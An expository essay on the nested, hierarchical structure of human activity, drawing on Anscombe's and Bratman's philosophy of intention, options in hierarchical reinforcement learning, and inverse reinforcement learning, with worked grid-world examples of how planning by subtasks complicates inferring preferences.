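# The hierarchical structure of human activity and what it means for modelling preferences

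## How human activity is nested, and how standard models describe choice

Human activity is nested. People carry out small actions as parts of larger activities, or for the sake of them, and much of what someone does in a given minute makes sense only in light of something that takes weeks or years. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have each described this structure in their own terms, usually calling it a hierarchy. The formal models that economists and AI researchers use to represent people's preferences mostly leave it out. They treat behaviour as a series of separate choices, each aimed at the outcomes with the highest score. Researchers disagree about whether this approach omits anything important.

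A neuroscientist presses the H key to type the word "hippocampus" in the methods paragraph of a grant application. The grant would fund three more years of the experiments that make up her career. The key press takes about a tenth of a second and the career about forty years. She doesn't consider whether to be a scientist as she presses the key. She has decided to apply for the grant and knows roughly what the paragraph has to cover, but she hasn't worked out the next sentence. If the funder turns out to want two pages instead of four, she will rewrite the paragraph and carry on with the application.

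### One movement under many descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe showed this structure in *Intention* (1957) by using an ordinary question, "Why are you doing that?" She defined intentional actions as those to which the question applies, where "Why?" asks for a reason. The question does not apply if the answer is "I did not know I was doing that." If the neuroscientist does not know that her typing annoys the person next door, then the same finger movements count as typing intentionally and annoying her neighbour unintentionally.

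Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water that someone has poisoned. He moves his arm up and down to work the pump, works the pump to refill a house's water supply, and refills the supply to poison the people inside. Anscombe counted this as one action with four ordered descriptions. Each description after the first gives the intention behind what the previous one describes, and the last gives an intention behind all the others. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, actions are intentional only "under a description".

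In a variation of this case, the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. His arm makes the same movements and the same people die, but his series of reasons stops at replenishing the water supply. The two cases are awkward for anyone who hopes to infer preferences from behaviour, because the man's behaviour is the same in both but his ends differ. Asking him doesn't fully settle the matter either. Anscombe also asked whether a man can determine what his intentions are just by announcing them.

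Anscombe held that one can keep asking "What for?" until the person names some respect in which the thing is desirable, after which the question has no further use. The neuroscientist might reach that point by answering that finding out how memory works is fascinating. Chains of reasons need not all end in the same place. Anscombe criticised Aristotle's argument that everything a person does has a single final end, though she agreed that intentional action requires some chains of reasons.

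It is also hard to say exactly when an action happens. No single stroke of the pump seems to be the moment at which the man poisons the household, and no single key press is the moment at which the neuroscientist applies for a grant, though she is applying for one all afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Anscombe saw no sharp line between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to the question why someone is doing B. Almost everything people do takes time, so a person in the early phases of an action has much the same relation to its completion as they have to an action they haven't yet begun. This fits badly with models that assign each choice to a single instant.

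### Three things "hierarchy" can mean

Anscombe set out an order among reasons, and said she was not describing psychological processes. Other writers use the same tree-shaped diagrams for different purposes, so it helps to distinguish three meanings of these diagrams.

One kind of hierarchy consists of parts within a whole. The word is part of the paragraph, and the paragraph is part of the application. *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control* (Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of fetching a glass of milk, which consists of walking to the fridge, opening the door, grasping the carton and so on. Once all the parts are there, the whole is there too. Uithol and colleagues point out that such a hierarchy describes an action without explaining it, since nothing can cause its own parts. It is also hard to imagine an experiment that could refute such a hierarchy, for example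 by showing that reaching is not part of grasping.

Levels can also be related as means and end. A grant application is a means to the grant, and an applicant can complete every step without getting the grant. The end can also be something other than an action, such as a state of the world (a funded laboratory) or an object. One means can replace another. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* gives the example of a person with an injured hand who takes the lid off the toothpaste with their teeth and then brushes as usual. Neuroscientists often add the causal claim that a goal, held somewhere in the brain, sets off the lower steps. But an end can be the reason for a step without a separate brain state triggering that step, and Uithol and colleagues doubt that causes run simply from higher levels to lower ones. Lower levels feed back into higher ones, and neighbouring movements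 affect each other. Several goals can also shape one movement at once, as when a swimmer's stroke serves both speed and the need to breathe.

For motor control, Uithol and colleagues prefer the last meaning, fast steps within slow ones. An element counts as higher because it lasts longer, which also gives it more influence. Their main illustration is a robot that Yamashita and Tani built in 2008, with a fully connected network of 180 units. Some units could change their activity quickly and others only slowly. After training, the fast units went through the same pattern every time the robot repeated a movement, while the slow units held steady for the whole task, although nobody had programmed a goal level into the network. Engineers also use this arrangement deliberately. In the schemes that *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* reviews, a high-level controller issues instructions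 less often, giving up some precision for a longer time horizon.

The three meanings roughly coincide in the neuroscientist's afternoon, so they are easy to confuse. But different arguments about preference depend on different meanings. The argument that hierarchy saves computation depends on parts and time scales, because a person must be able to select a bundle of steps as one unit and then carry it out for a while. Arguments about commitment depend on means and ends, and require the ends to stay fixed while the means change. If people value activities for their own sake, part and whole matter most, because writing the paragraph is then part of being a scientist as well as a step towards being paid for it.

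### From chains of reflexes to plans

Early psychologists had a much simpler account of how people string movements together, in which a sequence is a chain and needs no hierarchy. They proposed that each movement produces sensations in the muscles that trigger the next movement. Margaret Washburn, for example, thought the feel of pronouncing one syllable might be the stimulus for pronouncing the next.

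The neurophysiologist Karl Lashley attacked the chain theory in 1951. De Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel (2014), in *Everyday robotic action*, list three of his arguments. People can still carry out movements after losing sensory feedback from them. Some movements follow each other too fast for feedback from one to trigger the next. And the mistakes people make suggest that a plan was already in place. Lashley also noticed that the same movement can mean different things depending on the larger action it is part of, which is difficult to explain if each movement depends only on the one before it.

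Later measurements, including some of typing, bear this out. De Kleijn and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which Gentner and others filmed the hands of a typist who worked at 90 words a minute. For 96 percent of keystrokes, the finger began to move before the previous keystroke was complete, on average 137 milliseconds before. For 21 percent, it began before the previous keystroke had even started. Speakers likewise round their lips for the "u" in "tulip" before they pronounce the "t". Rosenbaum and colleagues (2007), in *The problem of serial order in behavior*, conclude from a range of such findings that the state of the nervous system can prepare a person for some future movements and not others, which is roughly what people mean by having a plan. They add that feedback may still play a large part.

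This is good evidence against chains, but it covers only stretches of a few seconds. Extending it from typing to a forty-year career would require further argument. Even within a few seconds, people look ahead only so far. In another experiment that de Kleijn and colleagues report, six people prepared lists of words to say aloud. Preparation time increased with the length of the list up to about ten one-syllable words and then levelled off, presumably because the speakers were preparing the first part and leaving the rest for later.

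In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram built a general theory around the plan, which they defined as a hierarchical process that controls the order in which an organism performs a sequence of operations. Its basic unit was a loop of test, operate, test, exit. A person hammering a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes if it isn't, checks again, and stops when it is. Striking contains smaller loops for raising the hammer and bringing it down, and nailing can be part of a larger loop for building a shelf.

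Their opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, is about how little of a plan people need in advance. Someone brushing their teeth can decide to answer a pile of letters after lunch without listing the correspondents or drafting the replies. The name of the activity is enough, and they work out the rest, such as finding a stamp or looking up a fact, when they get there. Miller and his co-authors called such plans "rough, sketchy, flexible anticipations". They also criticised allies such as the psychologist Edward Tolman, who held that a rat carries a map of its maze in its head. The critic Edwin Guthrie had replied that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought", because it didn't explain why the rat would ever move. Plans were meant to fill this gap between knowing and doing.

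They did not really show that the mind itself works in levels, because an observer can describe a task as a hierarchy even if the brain does not use one to control it. Uithol and colleagues and de Kleijn and colleagues both take this point from the neuroscientist David Badre. In 2004 Botvinick and Plaut trained a neural network with no built-in hierarchy to make coffee and tea. It learned both tasks, and when they degraded its internal layer, it made slips rather like those of absent-minded people. Cooper and Shallice objected that the errors came in the wrong proportions. They also argued that a system with no representation of goals cannot recognise that tossing a pancake and turning it with a spatula achieve the same result, unless someone trains it on both. The second objection seems to me more important for the study of preference, since knowing what someone would accept as a substitute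 is a large part of knowing what they want.

### The standard models, on a small grid

Halfway through the paragraph, the neuroscientist gets up for coffee. Suppose her floor has two rooms of nine squares each, separated by a wall (the middle column) with one doorway (+). She starts at S, the coffee machine is at C, and the printer is at P.

```
.  .  .  #  .  .  C
.  .  .  +  .  .  .
S  .  .  #  .  .  P
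```

A preference is a ranking of outcomes. For example, a person might rather have coffee than no coffee, and rather have it after a short walk than a long one. If she can compare any two outcomes and her ranking never runs in a circle, a modeller can describe her preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. When outcomes depend on chance, modellers usually assume that people choose the action with the highest average utility.

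Modellers describe a sequence of choices with a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts. The states are the 19 squares she can stand on. The actions, which are the primitive actions of this example, are one step up, down, left or right. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing on each square after each step. Here every step succeeds, except that walking into a wall leaves her where she was. The rewards are numbers assigned to what happens along the way, say 20 for reaching the coffee machine, which ends the walk, and minus 1 for every step. The quickest route takes eight steps, so her best possible total is 12. "Markov" means assuming that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. If the state is just her square, then how she got to the doorway and what she had in mind when she set out make no difference to what comes next.

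A policy is a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A flat policy picks each primitive action directly from the current state, with no larger unit in between. For this floor, it could be a table with one line per square.

Real people don't always take the best step. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that they are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

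P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and does as well as possible afterwards, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to her. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best action. If she is on the square just to the left of the doorway, stepping into the doorway has a Q of 15. Each of the other three steps has a Q of 13, because it wastes one move and she needs another to undo it. With β at 0, she chooses at random and goes through the door 25 percent of the time. This rises to about 71 percent with β at 1 and about 95 percent with β at 2.

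Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this by inferring the reward from the observed steps. Suppose an observer knows that she wants either the coffee or the printer, worth 20 to her in either case, and thinks the two equally likely. She goes up one square, then right six times, then up to the coffee machine. The first seven steps are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the observer learns nothing from them. With β at 1, the eighth is e² times as probable if she wants coffee, which shifts the odds to about 7.4 to 1 in favour of coffee. To get this result, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps, as though she had chosen afresh on every square, although she had settled on coffee before she stood up.

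AI researchers have a standard way of adding larger units of action. Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, contrast a flat agent, which can choose only actions such as "press the *a* key", with a hierarchical one that can also choose "log in to email account" and then carry out the steps. In the options framework, which Sutton and colleagues introduced, such a course of action is called an option. Li, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Credit assignment in hierarchical option transfer*, give its three parts: the set of states in which it can start, a policy for what to do while it runs, and a condition for when it ends. "Go to the doorway" could start on any square of the left-hand room, follow the shortest path, and end in the doorway. With a second option, from the doorway to the coffee machine, the walk takes two choices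 instead of eight.

Boltzmann rationality also works with options. Li and colleagues use the same formula in their model of students learning sequences of key presses, but they apply it to the choice of key, after the model has selected an option. So noisy choice and flat choice are separate assumptions, even though modellers often make both together.

Options change the units of choice but not the reward. The neuroscientist still gets 20 for the coffee and loses 1 for each step. Botvinick and Weinstein also describe a "pseudo-reward" that marks an option's goal, such as reaching the doorway, while the option runs. But the doorway has no value to her in itself, and if the coffee machine were moved into her own room, she would have no reason to go to the doorway.

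### Four views of the nesting

The shortcut view is that people nest their activities because they have too little time to plan every small step, and that their preferences are still about outcomes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for this view from the limits of computation. The commitment view, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is that an intention is a commitment that guides later reasoning in ways no utility function captures. The activity view is that people value the ongoing activity itself, such as doing science, more than the outcomes it produces. The flat view is that a model without levels is good enough if the modeller puts the right things into the state and the reward.

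These views differ on what would happen if the neuroscientist could recalculate her whole life at every key press. If nesting is a shortcut, she could drop it and lose nothing, but if doing science is what she values, faster calculation gives her no reason to stop. The views also differ on whether "has decided to apply for the grant" can be added to the description of the state, next to the square she is standing on, or whether that only renames the commitment. They differ on what she should do if a slightly better project turns up when the application is half written. They also have different implications for how an observer, human or machine, who sees her press the H key should work out what she would want help with.

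## The view that hierarchy is a shortcut for minds with limited time to plan

In principle, the neuroscientist could choose her key presses as a chess program chooses moves, by comparing whole sequences of them. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, considers the same possibility for someone writing an essay. The writer instead commits to the essay, chooses between subtasks such as writing the introduction and doing more reading, and only later chooses words, keystrokes and muscle commands. Russell says people work this way because they don't have the computing power to do it any other way. He calls the commitments defeasible, meaning the writer can drop them for good reason.

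Russell's larger aim is to build machines that learn what people want by watching them, but human limitations make this difficult. Someone who loses at chess made a move that led to a forced loss, and a machine that assumed they were perfectly rational might infer that they wanted to lose. Hierarchy can cause a similar mistake, because a person is always in the middle of several overlapping activities, and a machine that doesn't account for them will probably misread what the person is doing.

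But Russell does not make hierarchy part of what people want. He describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. A complete future includes everything that happens along the way as well as the outcome. On this view, the neuroscientist ranks complete futures. She cannot search through them all, so she settles on an application, then a paragraph, then a word.

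### How much the shortcut saves

Suppose someone plans a walk of 20 moves, with four possible directions for each move. There are 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. If the walker already knows three places to pass through, five moves apart, they can plan four stretches of five moves separately. Each stretch has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, which makes 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 in all. More generally, splitting n moves with b choices each into k equal stretches cuts the number of sequences to consider from bⁿ to k × b^(n/k).

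The walker needs to know where to split the walk. But even with ten candidates for each of the three places, they would need only 31 searches of 1,024 sequences each, one from the start and one from each of the 30 candidates. They would then compare 1,000 combinations of places.

These figures exaggerate the advantage, because many of the trillion sequences end on the same square, and a planner that stores a value for each square does not need to list them. The two-room floor with 19 squares has only 76 pairs of a square and a step, so a flat planner can handle it easily. Flat planning takes a lot of computation when there are a great many states, and the number of states can grow quickly. If it also mattered which of ten lights were on, the 19 squares would become 19,456 states. Larger units of action help here too, because the planner can ignore details that matter only while a unit is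 running. Botvinick and Weinstein give the example of cooking pasta. Someone planning an evening can think ahead to the plate of pasta without keeping track of whether the tap is on, since they will turn it off while cooking.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) set out the options framework in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* and measured how much planning it saved on a grid of four rooms. Their planner worked out the value of each square in repeated rounds, starting from the goal. With single steps only, correct values spread outwards by one square per round. With options for walking to the hallways between rooms, the planner had a complete and optimal policy after two rounds. This case was favourable because the goal was itself a hallway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, so the planner also needed single steps. Sutton and colleagues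 also warn that adding options can slow planning because there is more to consider.

Memory is another limit. Botvinick and Weinstein simulated planners with a 10 percent chance of losing their place at each step of planning. Being able to jump straight to the expected result of an option could determine whether these planners found the goal at all.

A human life is a far larger planning problem than any of these grids. In *Hierarchical Planning for Mobile Manipulation*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell estimate that it involves 20 trillion primitive motor commands, with perhaps a hundred for typing a character and a billion for writing a conference paper. Their planner for a room-tidying robot had to work out each high-level plan in full detail before it could tell whether the plan was feasible and how efficient it would be. It became too slow with more than about five objects. They point out that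 people commit to plans such as "run for president" without working out the movements.

Committing to a plan early can lead to mistakes, as Wolfe and colleagues illustrate with a one-armed robot. It has to move a cookbook from the counter to the shelf and a remote control from the shelf to the coffee table. If it fixes the order before looking at the details, it may move the remote first and waste a trip, or move the book first and find that the book now blocks the remote. The case for hierarchy is that the planning it saves usually outweighs such mistakes.

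### The value of an option

Sutton and colleagues give an equation for the best that an agent can do when it chooses among options. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

V(s) = max over o in O(s) of E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(k−1)·r_k + γ^k·V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, O(s) is the set of options that can start there, and o is one of them. Option o runs for k steps, produces the rewards r₁ to r_k, and ends in a new state, s′. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less whenever it is below 1. E is the average over chance, since the agent may not know how long the option will take or where it will end. "Max" means that the agent takes the option with the highest total. V(s′) is the value of the new state, which the same equation determines, so the usual method is to work backwards from the goal. A single step is an option with k equal to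 1.

Suppose the neuroscientist moves to a floor where a wall with three doors separates her office from the coffee room. Doors A and B are ordinary. Door F is a fire door that anyone may use, though she has never thought of it as a way out.

```
.  .  A  .  .
.  .  #  C  .
.  .  F  .  .
.  S  #  .  .
.  .  #  .  .
.  .  B  .  .
```

As before, she starts at S, each step costs 1, the coffee at C is worth 20, and there is no discounting. Door A is two steps from the coffee, so its value is 20 − 2 = 18. Door B is five steps from the coffee, so its value is 20 − 5 = 15. She needs four steps to reach A and three to reach B. Leaving by A is worth −4 + 18 = 14 and leaving by B is worth −3 + 15 = 12, so under the equation she leaves by A.

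The equation includes the effort of walking but not of planning. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) also subtracts the effort of planning each stretch from the reward for that stretch.

### Three ways of doing well

The fire door, F, is still a better way to the coffee than door A, since the walk takes four steps and earns 16. She misses this route because she plans in two stages, leaving the office by A or B and then walking to the machine, and no plan of that form goes through F. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes three kinds of optimality that help describe such routes. An optimal policy earns the most of any policy, while a hierarchically optimal policy earns the most of any that fit the given hierarchy. A recursively optimal policy does each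 subtask as well as possible considered by itself, given how the smaller subtasks inside it are done, whether or not this is best for the whole task.

| Kind of policy | Her route | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | through F | 4 | 16 |
| Hierarchically optimal | through A | 6 | 14 |
| Recursively optimal | through B | 8 | 12 |

She goes through B if she treats "leave the office" as a separate task and takes the shortest path out. B is the nearer door, and if she considers only the subtask, she has no reason to avoid it, even though it is on the wrong side for coffee. In Dietterich's own example, a robot leaves a room by the nearer of two doors even when the other would get it to its goal sooner.

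Someone who solves a subtask without regard to its context can reuse the solution whenever the subtask comes up, which is a good reason to do so even if it may look like bad planning. The neuroscientist leaves her office to get lunch, to catch a train and to collect her printing, and she would rather not work out the best door each time. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a compromise in which the designer includes relevant facts, such as the destination, in a subtask where they matter. The neuroscientist could learn "leave the office for coffee" as a separate routine, but she would then have one more routine to learn.

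Another remedy is to attach the right values to the doors. If she counted A as worth 18 and B as worth 15 while planning how to leave, the subtask would lead her to A. Dietterich found that in practice programmers have to guess these values and can easily get them wrong. In a version of his maze where the robot can also walk back, a natural-looking definition of the second subtask makes it move back and forth between the left and right rooms forever, even though it completes each subtask perfectly.

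People also have hierarchies that leave out good plans. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine someone who needs to cross a city and considers only walking or taking a taxi, because both have worked well before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be faster, but it doesn't occur to them. If they take a taxi, it would be wrong to conclude from this that they like riding in taxis.

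So a sensible planner can act in ways that no flat maximiser with the same preferences would. A flat maximiser at S goes up, towards F. A flat Boltzmann-rational planner with β = 1 sometimes errs, but it would begin with the two steps down towards B less than 1 percent of the time, whereas someone who plans by subtasks may go that way every morning.

Her next step can also depend on which task she has already begun. Sutton and colleagues note that picking up an object and putting it down may require different movements in the same intermediate state. A flat policy that depends only on the current state cannot reproduce this difference.

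### When to abandon an option

Russell's commitments can be dropped, and the options framework gives one account of when to drop them. At each step the agent can compare the value of continuing with the value of stopping and choosing again. Sutton and colleagues proved that if it switches whenever choosing again is worth more, its expected total never falls and will usually rise. Suppose the neuroscientist, on her way up to A, notices the fire door beside her. Continuing to A is worth 15 from there, and stepping through F is worth 17, so she should switch.

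In a demonstration, an agent crossed an open space using seven landmarks, with an option for heading straight to each. It took 600 steps when it completed every option and 474 when it could switch options early, which let it cut corners. The shortest possible path took 425 steps. Checking whether to switch took almost no extra computation, because the agent had already computed the values it needed.

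An agent could even choose again at every step, and so never follow an option for more than one step at a time. Its options would still be useful because they made the values quicker to compute. This result fits the shortcut view well, because on that view the reason to stick to a plan is that reconsidering takes effort, and the reason is weak when reconsidering takes little effort. The comparison assumes that the stored values are accurate, however, which is hard to justify for something like a half-written grant application.

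### Where hierarchy belongs

The shortcut view treats hierarchy as part of how people turn preferences into behaviour. A person has preferences over complete futures but a limited mind, so they pursue those preferences using a stock of routines and subgoals, and their behaviour depends on both. If the neuroscientist leaves the office by door B and a colleague in the same office leaves by door A, they may want exactly the same thing. An observer who explains the difference by preferences alone will have to invent a preference, such as a dislike of door A. Cundy and Filan describe hierarchy as "a shortcut for efficient planning", and they built this distinction between preferences and planning routines into a method for inferring a simulated taxi driver's rewards from its routes.

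The mathematics supports the division. Sutton and colleagues point out that adding options to a problem doesn't change the best achievable value, because an agent can do just as well with single steps. The subgoals don't count as preferences either. Dietterich uses the pseudo-rewards for reaching them only while the agent is learning, and doesn't include them in the value of the resulting policy.

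Cognitive scientists have a broader programme along these lines, called resource-rational analysis. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), it explains behaviour as rational once the agent's utility function includes a penalty for thinking. AI safety researchers have adopted it because the people AI systems are meant to serve have limited cognitive abilities. The paper adds that people may not have rational preferences, in which case there may be no consistent ranking of futures behind the shortcuts.

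If hierarchy is a response to limits, removing the limits should make it unnecessary. Nobody can remove these limits from a person, but *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) reports a similar test on a simulated reader. With limited memory and vision, the simulated reader directed its gaze strategically, balancing comprehension against effort. The strategic eye movements disappeared when it had unlimited memory or could see the whole text at once. This only partly supports the view, because the researchers had built the levels of the hierarchy into the model. The result shows how the simulated reader used those levels, but leaves open whether a mind without limits would have any.

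### The doubt about undertakings

The main doubt about the shortcut view is that people also seem to care about their undertakings themselves. Suppose someone offered to run the neuroscientist's experiments for her and publish the same findings under her name. If her career were only a convenient way to organise the search for good outcomes, she should accept and be glad of the free time. But she might well refuse, because she wants to do the science herself.

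Defenders of the view can reply that her utility function may include this, since preferences over complete futures can distinguish a future in which she does the experiments from one in which somebody else does. The formal models also allow such preferences. In Botvinick and Weinstein's account, an agent's knowledge of an option includes the reward it can expect while carrying it out, such as how pleasant it is to buy cinema tickets online. Cundy and Filan let the taxi driver enter up to five squares without penalty, and suggest that these could be places where the driver enjoys driving.

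In the grid, the same walk can come from a planning shortcut or from a preference. Suppose there is a window at door B, and the view is worth 5 to the neuroscientist. The walk through B is now worth 17, one more than the walk through F, so it is the best route. She takes the same eight steps as she did when she was leaving by the nearest door. An observer could tell the two cases apart by pointing out the fire door. She would start using it if she had been avoiding the effort of planning, but would keep using B if she likes the view.

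A pleasant view is easy to model because she enjoys it at one spot, and the modeller can attach a number to that spot. Wanting to see a research project through is harder to model because the value of doing so depends on what she has already done. The modeller would have to include that history in the state. This is possible, so the reply works mathematically, but it gives up part of the original claim. A utility function that rewards doing science refers to an activity with its own parts, such as designing experiments and writing up the results, so some of the hierarchy is now in the preferences themselves.

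## The view that intentions are commitments which utility leaves out

Before the neuroscientist decided to apply for the grant, she already wanted it and believed that applying was the way to get it. Her desires and beliefs are much the same after the decision, but according to the philosopher Michael Bratman, she also has a new state of mind, an intention, which is neither a desire nor a belief. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) developed a theory of planning that treats each intention as an element of a partial plan.

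Other philosophers had hoped to explain intention with desire and belief alone. In 1963 Donald Davidson analysed acting with an intention as acting from a desire and a belief that the action would serve it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson later saw a gap in this account. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet for the desire and belief to explain.

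Bratman starts from intentions about the future. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asks why people form them when they could decide everything at the last moment. One reason is that deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. The other is that people need to coordinate with each other and with their later selves.

### A flight home on Sunday

In Bratman's example, he is staying at a hotel on a weekend trip and intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles when he will leave, so he can stop comparing Sunday with Monday, and his spouse can arrange to meet him when he lands.

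His plan is partial, because it doesn't yet include a time for leaving the hotel or a way of getting to the airport. It is also nested, since taking a cab would be part of getting to the airport, which is part of flying home. The gaps are problems he has to solve in time. Bratman calls this requirement means-end coherence. A person must fill in a plan with at least as many of the steps as they believe they need by now. He can leave the journey to the airport open on Friday, but not by late Sunday afternoon if he still intends to catch the flight.

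He could get there by the hotel's afternoon limo, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. That plan filters out the limo, so he doesn't weigh its comfort against the pleasure of seeing his friend. The filter rests on a norm of consistency, which is that someone should be able to carry out all their plans together if their beliefs are true.

A cab or a bus after the meeting would pass the filter. Bratman does what the standard models describe only at this point, when he weighs speed and convenience against cost. He decides to take a cab at six, and at six he tries to take one without deciding again.

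The third norm is stability. If he hears on Saturday about a good concert on Sunday night, he will normally keep his plan to fly, since plans he kept reconsidering would be no use to him or his spouse. But he can change his plan for good reason, and he must change it if the airline cancels the flight, because he can't rationally intend to do what he believes he can't do.

Leaving steps open helps keep plans consistent as well as saving effort. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch and to buy a book afterwards. The two plans conflict if the person has already decided to pay for the book in cash, but not if they have left the method of payment open, because they can still use a card.

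### Wanting two things and intending one

Desires can't do this filtering, because people can reasonably want things that exclude each other. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, imagines wanting to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing that there isn't time for both. Having both desires is not irrational, but intending to do both would be, because he could not combine the two intentions into a plan that fits what he believes.

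A defender of utility can answer that this compares intentions with the wrong thing. A utility function ranks whole outcomes rather than separate wants, so if finishing the paper ranks above playing basketball, no conflict remains. This is a fair reply to the basketball case, but it works less well for ties, which Bratman also mentions. Suppose the cab and the bus rank equally. Once the traveller has settled on the cab, it makes sense to book one and pointless to look for the bus stop, even though the original ranking still puts the two level. A modeller could add a small bonus for the cab at that moment, but the bonus would only record the decision.

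Intending to do something is also different from doing it intentionally. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but each shot is difficult, so he improves his chances of hitting one by trying for both. If he hits the first target through skill, he hits it intentionally. But he can't have intended to hit it. If he had, then by symmetry he would have intended to hit the second one too, and his intentions would be inconsistent, even though his strategy is sensible.

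The neuroscientist could likewise apply to two funders whose rules allow her to accept only one award. She would be trying for each, but she couldn't plan on having both. An observer who saw her working hard on one application could conclude that she wants the award, but not that she is planning the next three years around it.

### Whether intending something gives a reason to do it

If intending to do something gave people a reason to do it, they could create a reason for a foolish act just by deciding on it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and it is a serious objection to any theory in which intending an option adds weight to it.

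Bratman's theory mostly avoids it. On his account, intentions supply "framework reasons", which affect the options a person considers but don't count in favour of one option as desires and beliefs do. The intention to fly on Sunday gives the traveller a reason to think about cabs and ignore the afternoon limo, but it doesn't make Sunday a better day to travel. Bratman also assumes that practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying rational desires, so these reasons have force only because planning in general helps people get what they want.

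Some of the apparent pull of an intention comes from ordinary changes in the world. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski 2016) lists three supports for the stability of intentions in Bratman's work. One is a snowball effect, in which acting on an intention brings the goal nearer and makes rival goals more distant, and other people may be let down if the plan changes. Once the neuroscientist has written half the application, for example, finishing it takes half as much work. A utility model can represent these changes. The other two supports, the cost of reconsidering and the usefulness of habits that discourage it, are closer to the shortcut view.

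A harder version of the objection concerns single cases. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, among others, have asked why anyone should keep their plans coherent on an occasion when incoherence would do no harm. Kolodny suggested that the demand for coherence might be a concern for "psychic tidiness". In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) concedes that the general usefulness of planning doesn't fully explain the force of the norms of coherence in a particular case. He adds that these norms track conditions for governing oneself, both at one time and over time. For example, someone who intends both to fly home on Sunday and to stay until Monday isn't really governing what they do that weekend.

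This answer gives a reason to people who have a reason to govern their own lives, which is probably most people. But it makes the norm depend on self-governance, which a person might value more or less, and a utility theorist could try to include that value in the ranking. The bootstrapping objection therefore defeats the idea that intentions are extra weights, but not the idea that they help organise deliberation.

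Bratman and Russell both think that limited minds need commitments and that commitments serve further ends. They differ over whether people would still need commitments if thinking took no time or effort. Even then, the neuroscientist's colleagues would need to know which project she was going to pursue, and they couldn't work that out by calculation alone if two projects were equally good.

### Persistent goals

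Computer scientists took up the theory because they wanted machines that could act before finishing their plans. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990) tried to define intention by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal, which an agent has if it believes something is not yet true, has the goal of making it true, and will keep that goal until it believes either that it has succeeded or that success will never be possible.

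Taken literally, this makes agents too stubborn. The neuroscientist would have to keep pursuing the grant even after her university offered to pay for everything. Cohen and Levesque therefore let an agent hold an intention relative to other beliefs and goals, and drop it when those change. She could keep the goal of winning the grant only while she needs the money.

The definition uses belief, goals and time, with no separate symbol for intention. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, counts this as one of the definition's strengths. Another is that agents do not have to intend everything they foresee. The neuroscientist can know that her typing will annoy her neighbour without intending to annoy him.

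But the computer scientist Munindar Singh found that the logic had odd results. An agent can have a persistent goal only for something it believes is not yet true, and an agent that has just done something believes it has been done. So the agent can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row, such as typing the two *p*s in "hippocampus". Singh also showed that agents in this theory cannot maintain several intentions at once, and that under certain conditions a goal is bound to come about even if the agent does nothing to achieve it. Creel repairs the definitions by adding an operator for what the agent expects. These are faults in one formalisation, and engineers still built working systems on it, including an industrial robotics application and a system for teams of software agents.

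*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gives intention its own symbol and treats it as being as basic as belief and desire, rather than reducing it to them. The success of both approaches suggests that logic alone will not settle whether intention is a basic state. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (Cariani, 2024) argues that the question hardly matters for building an agent, as long as intentions function differently from other desires.

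### The belief-desire-intention architecture

Bratman and colleagues turned this role of intentions into a software design with separate stores for beliefs, desires, adopted plans and known recipes for action. One process proposes ways to fill gaps in the current plans, and another looks for new opportunities when the world changes. A filter blocks proposals that don't fit the existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. Whatever it chooses is added to its plans, which the filter uses to check later proposals.

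The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. For instance, it could check only whether two activities overlap in time. Such a filter will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" when it lets through an option that doesn't fit, and "clogged" when it blocks one that does.

An early robot worked partly in this way. Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987), in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, gave it explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and it could start acting on a plan before working out all the details.

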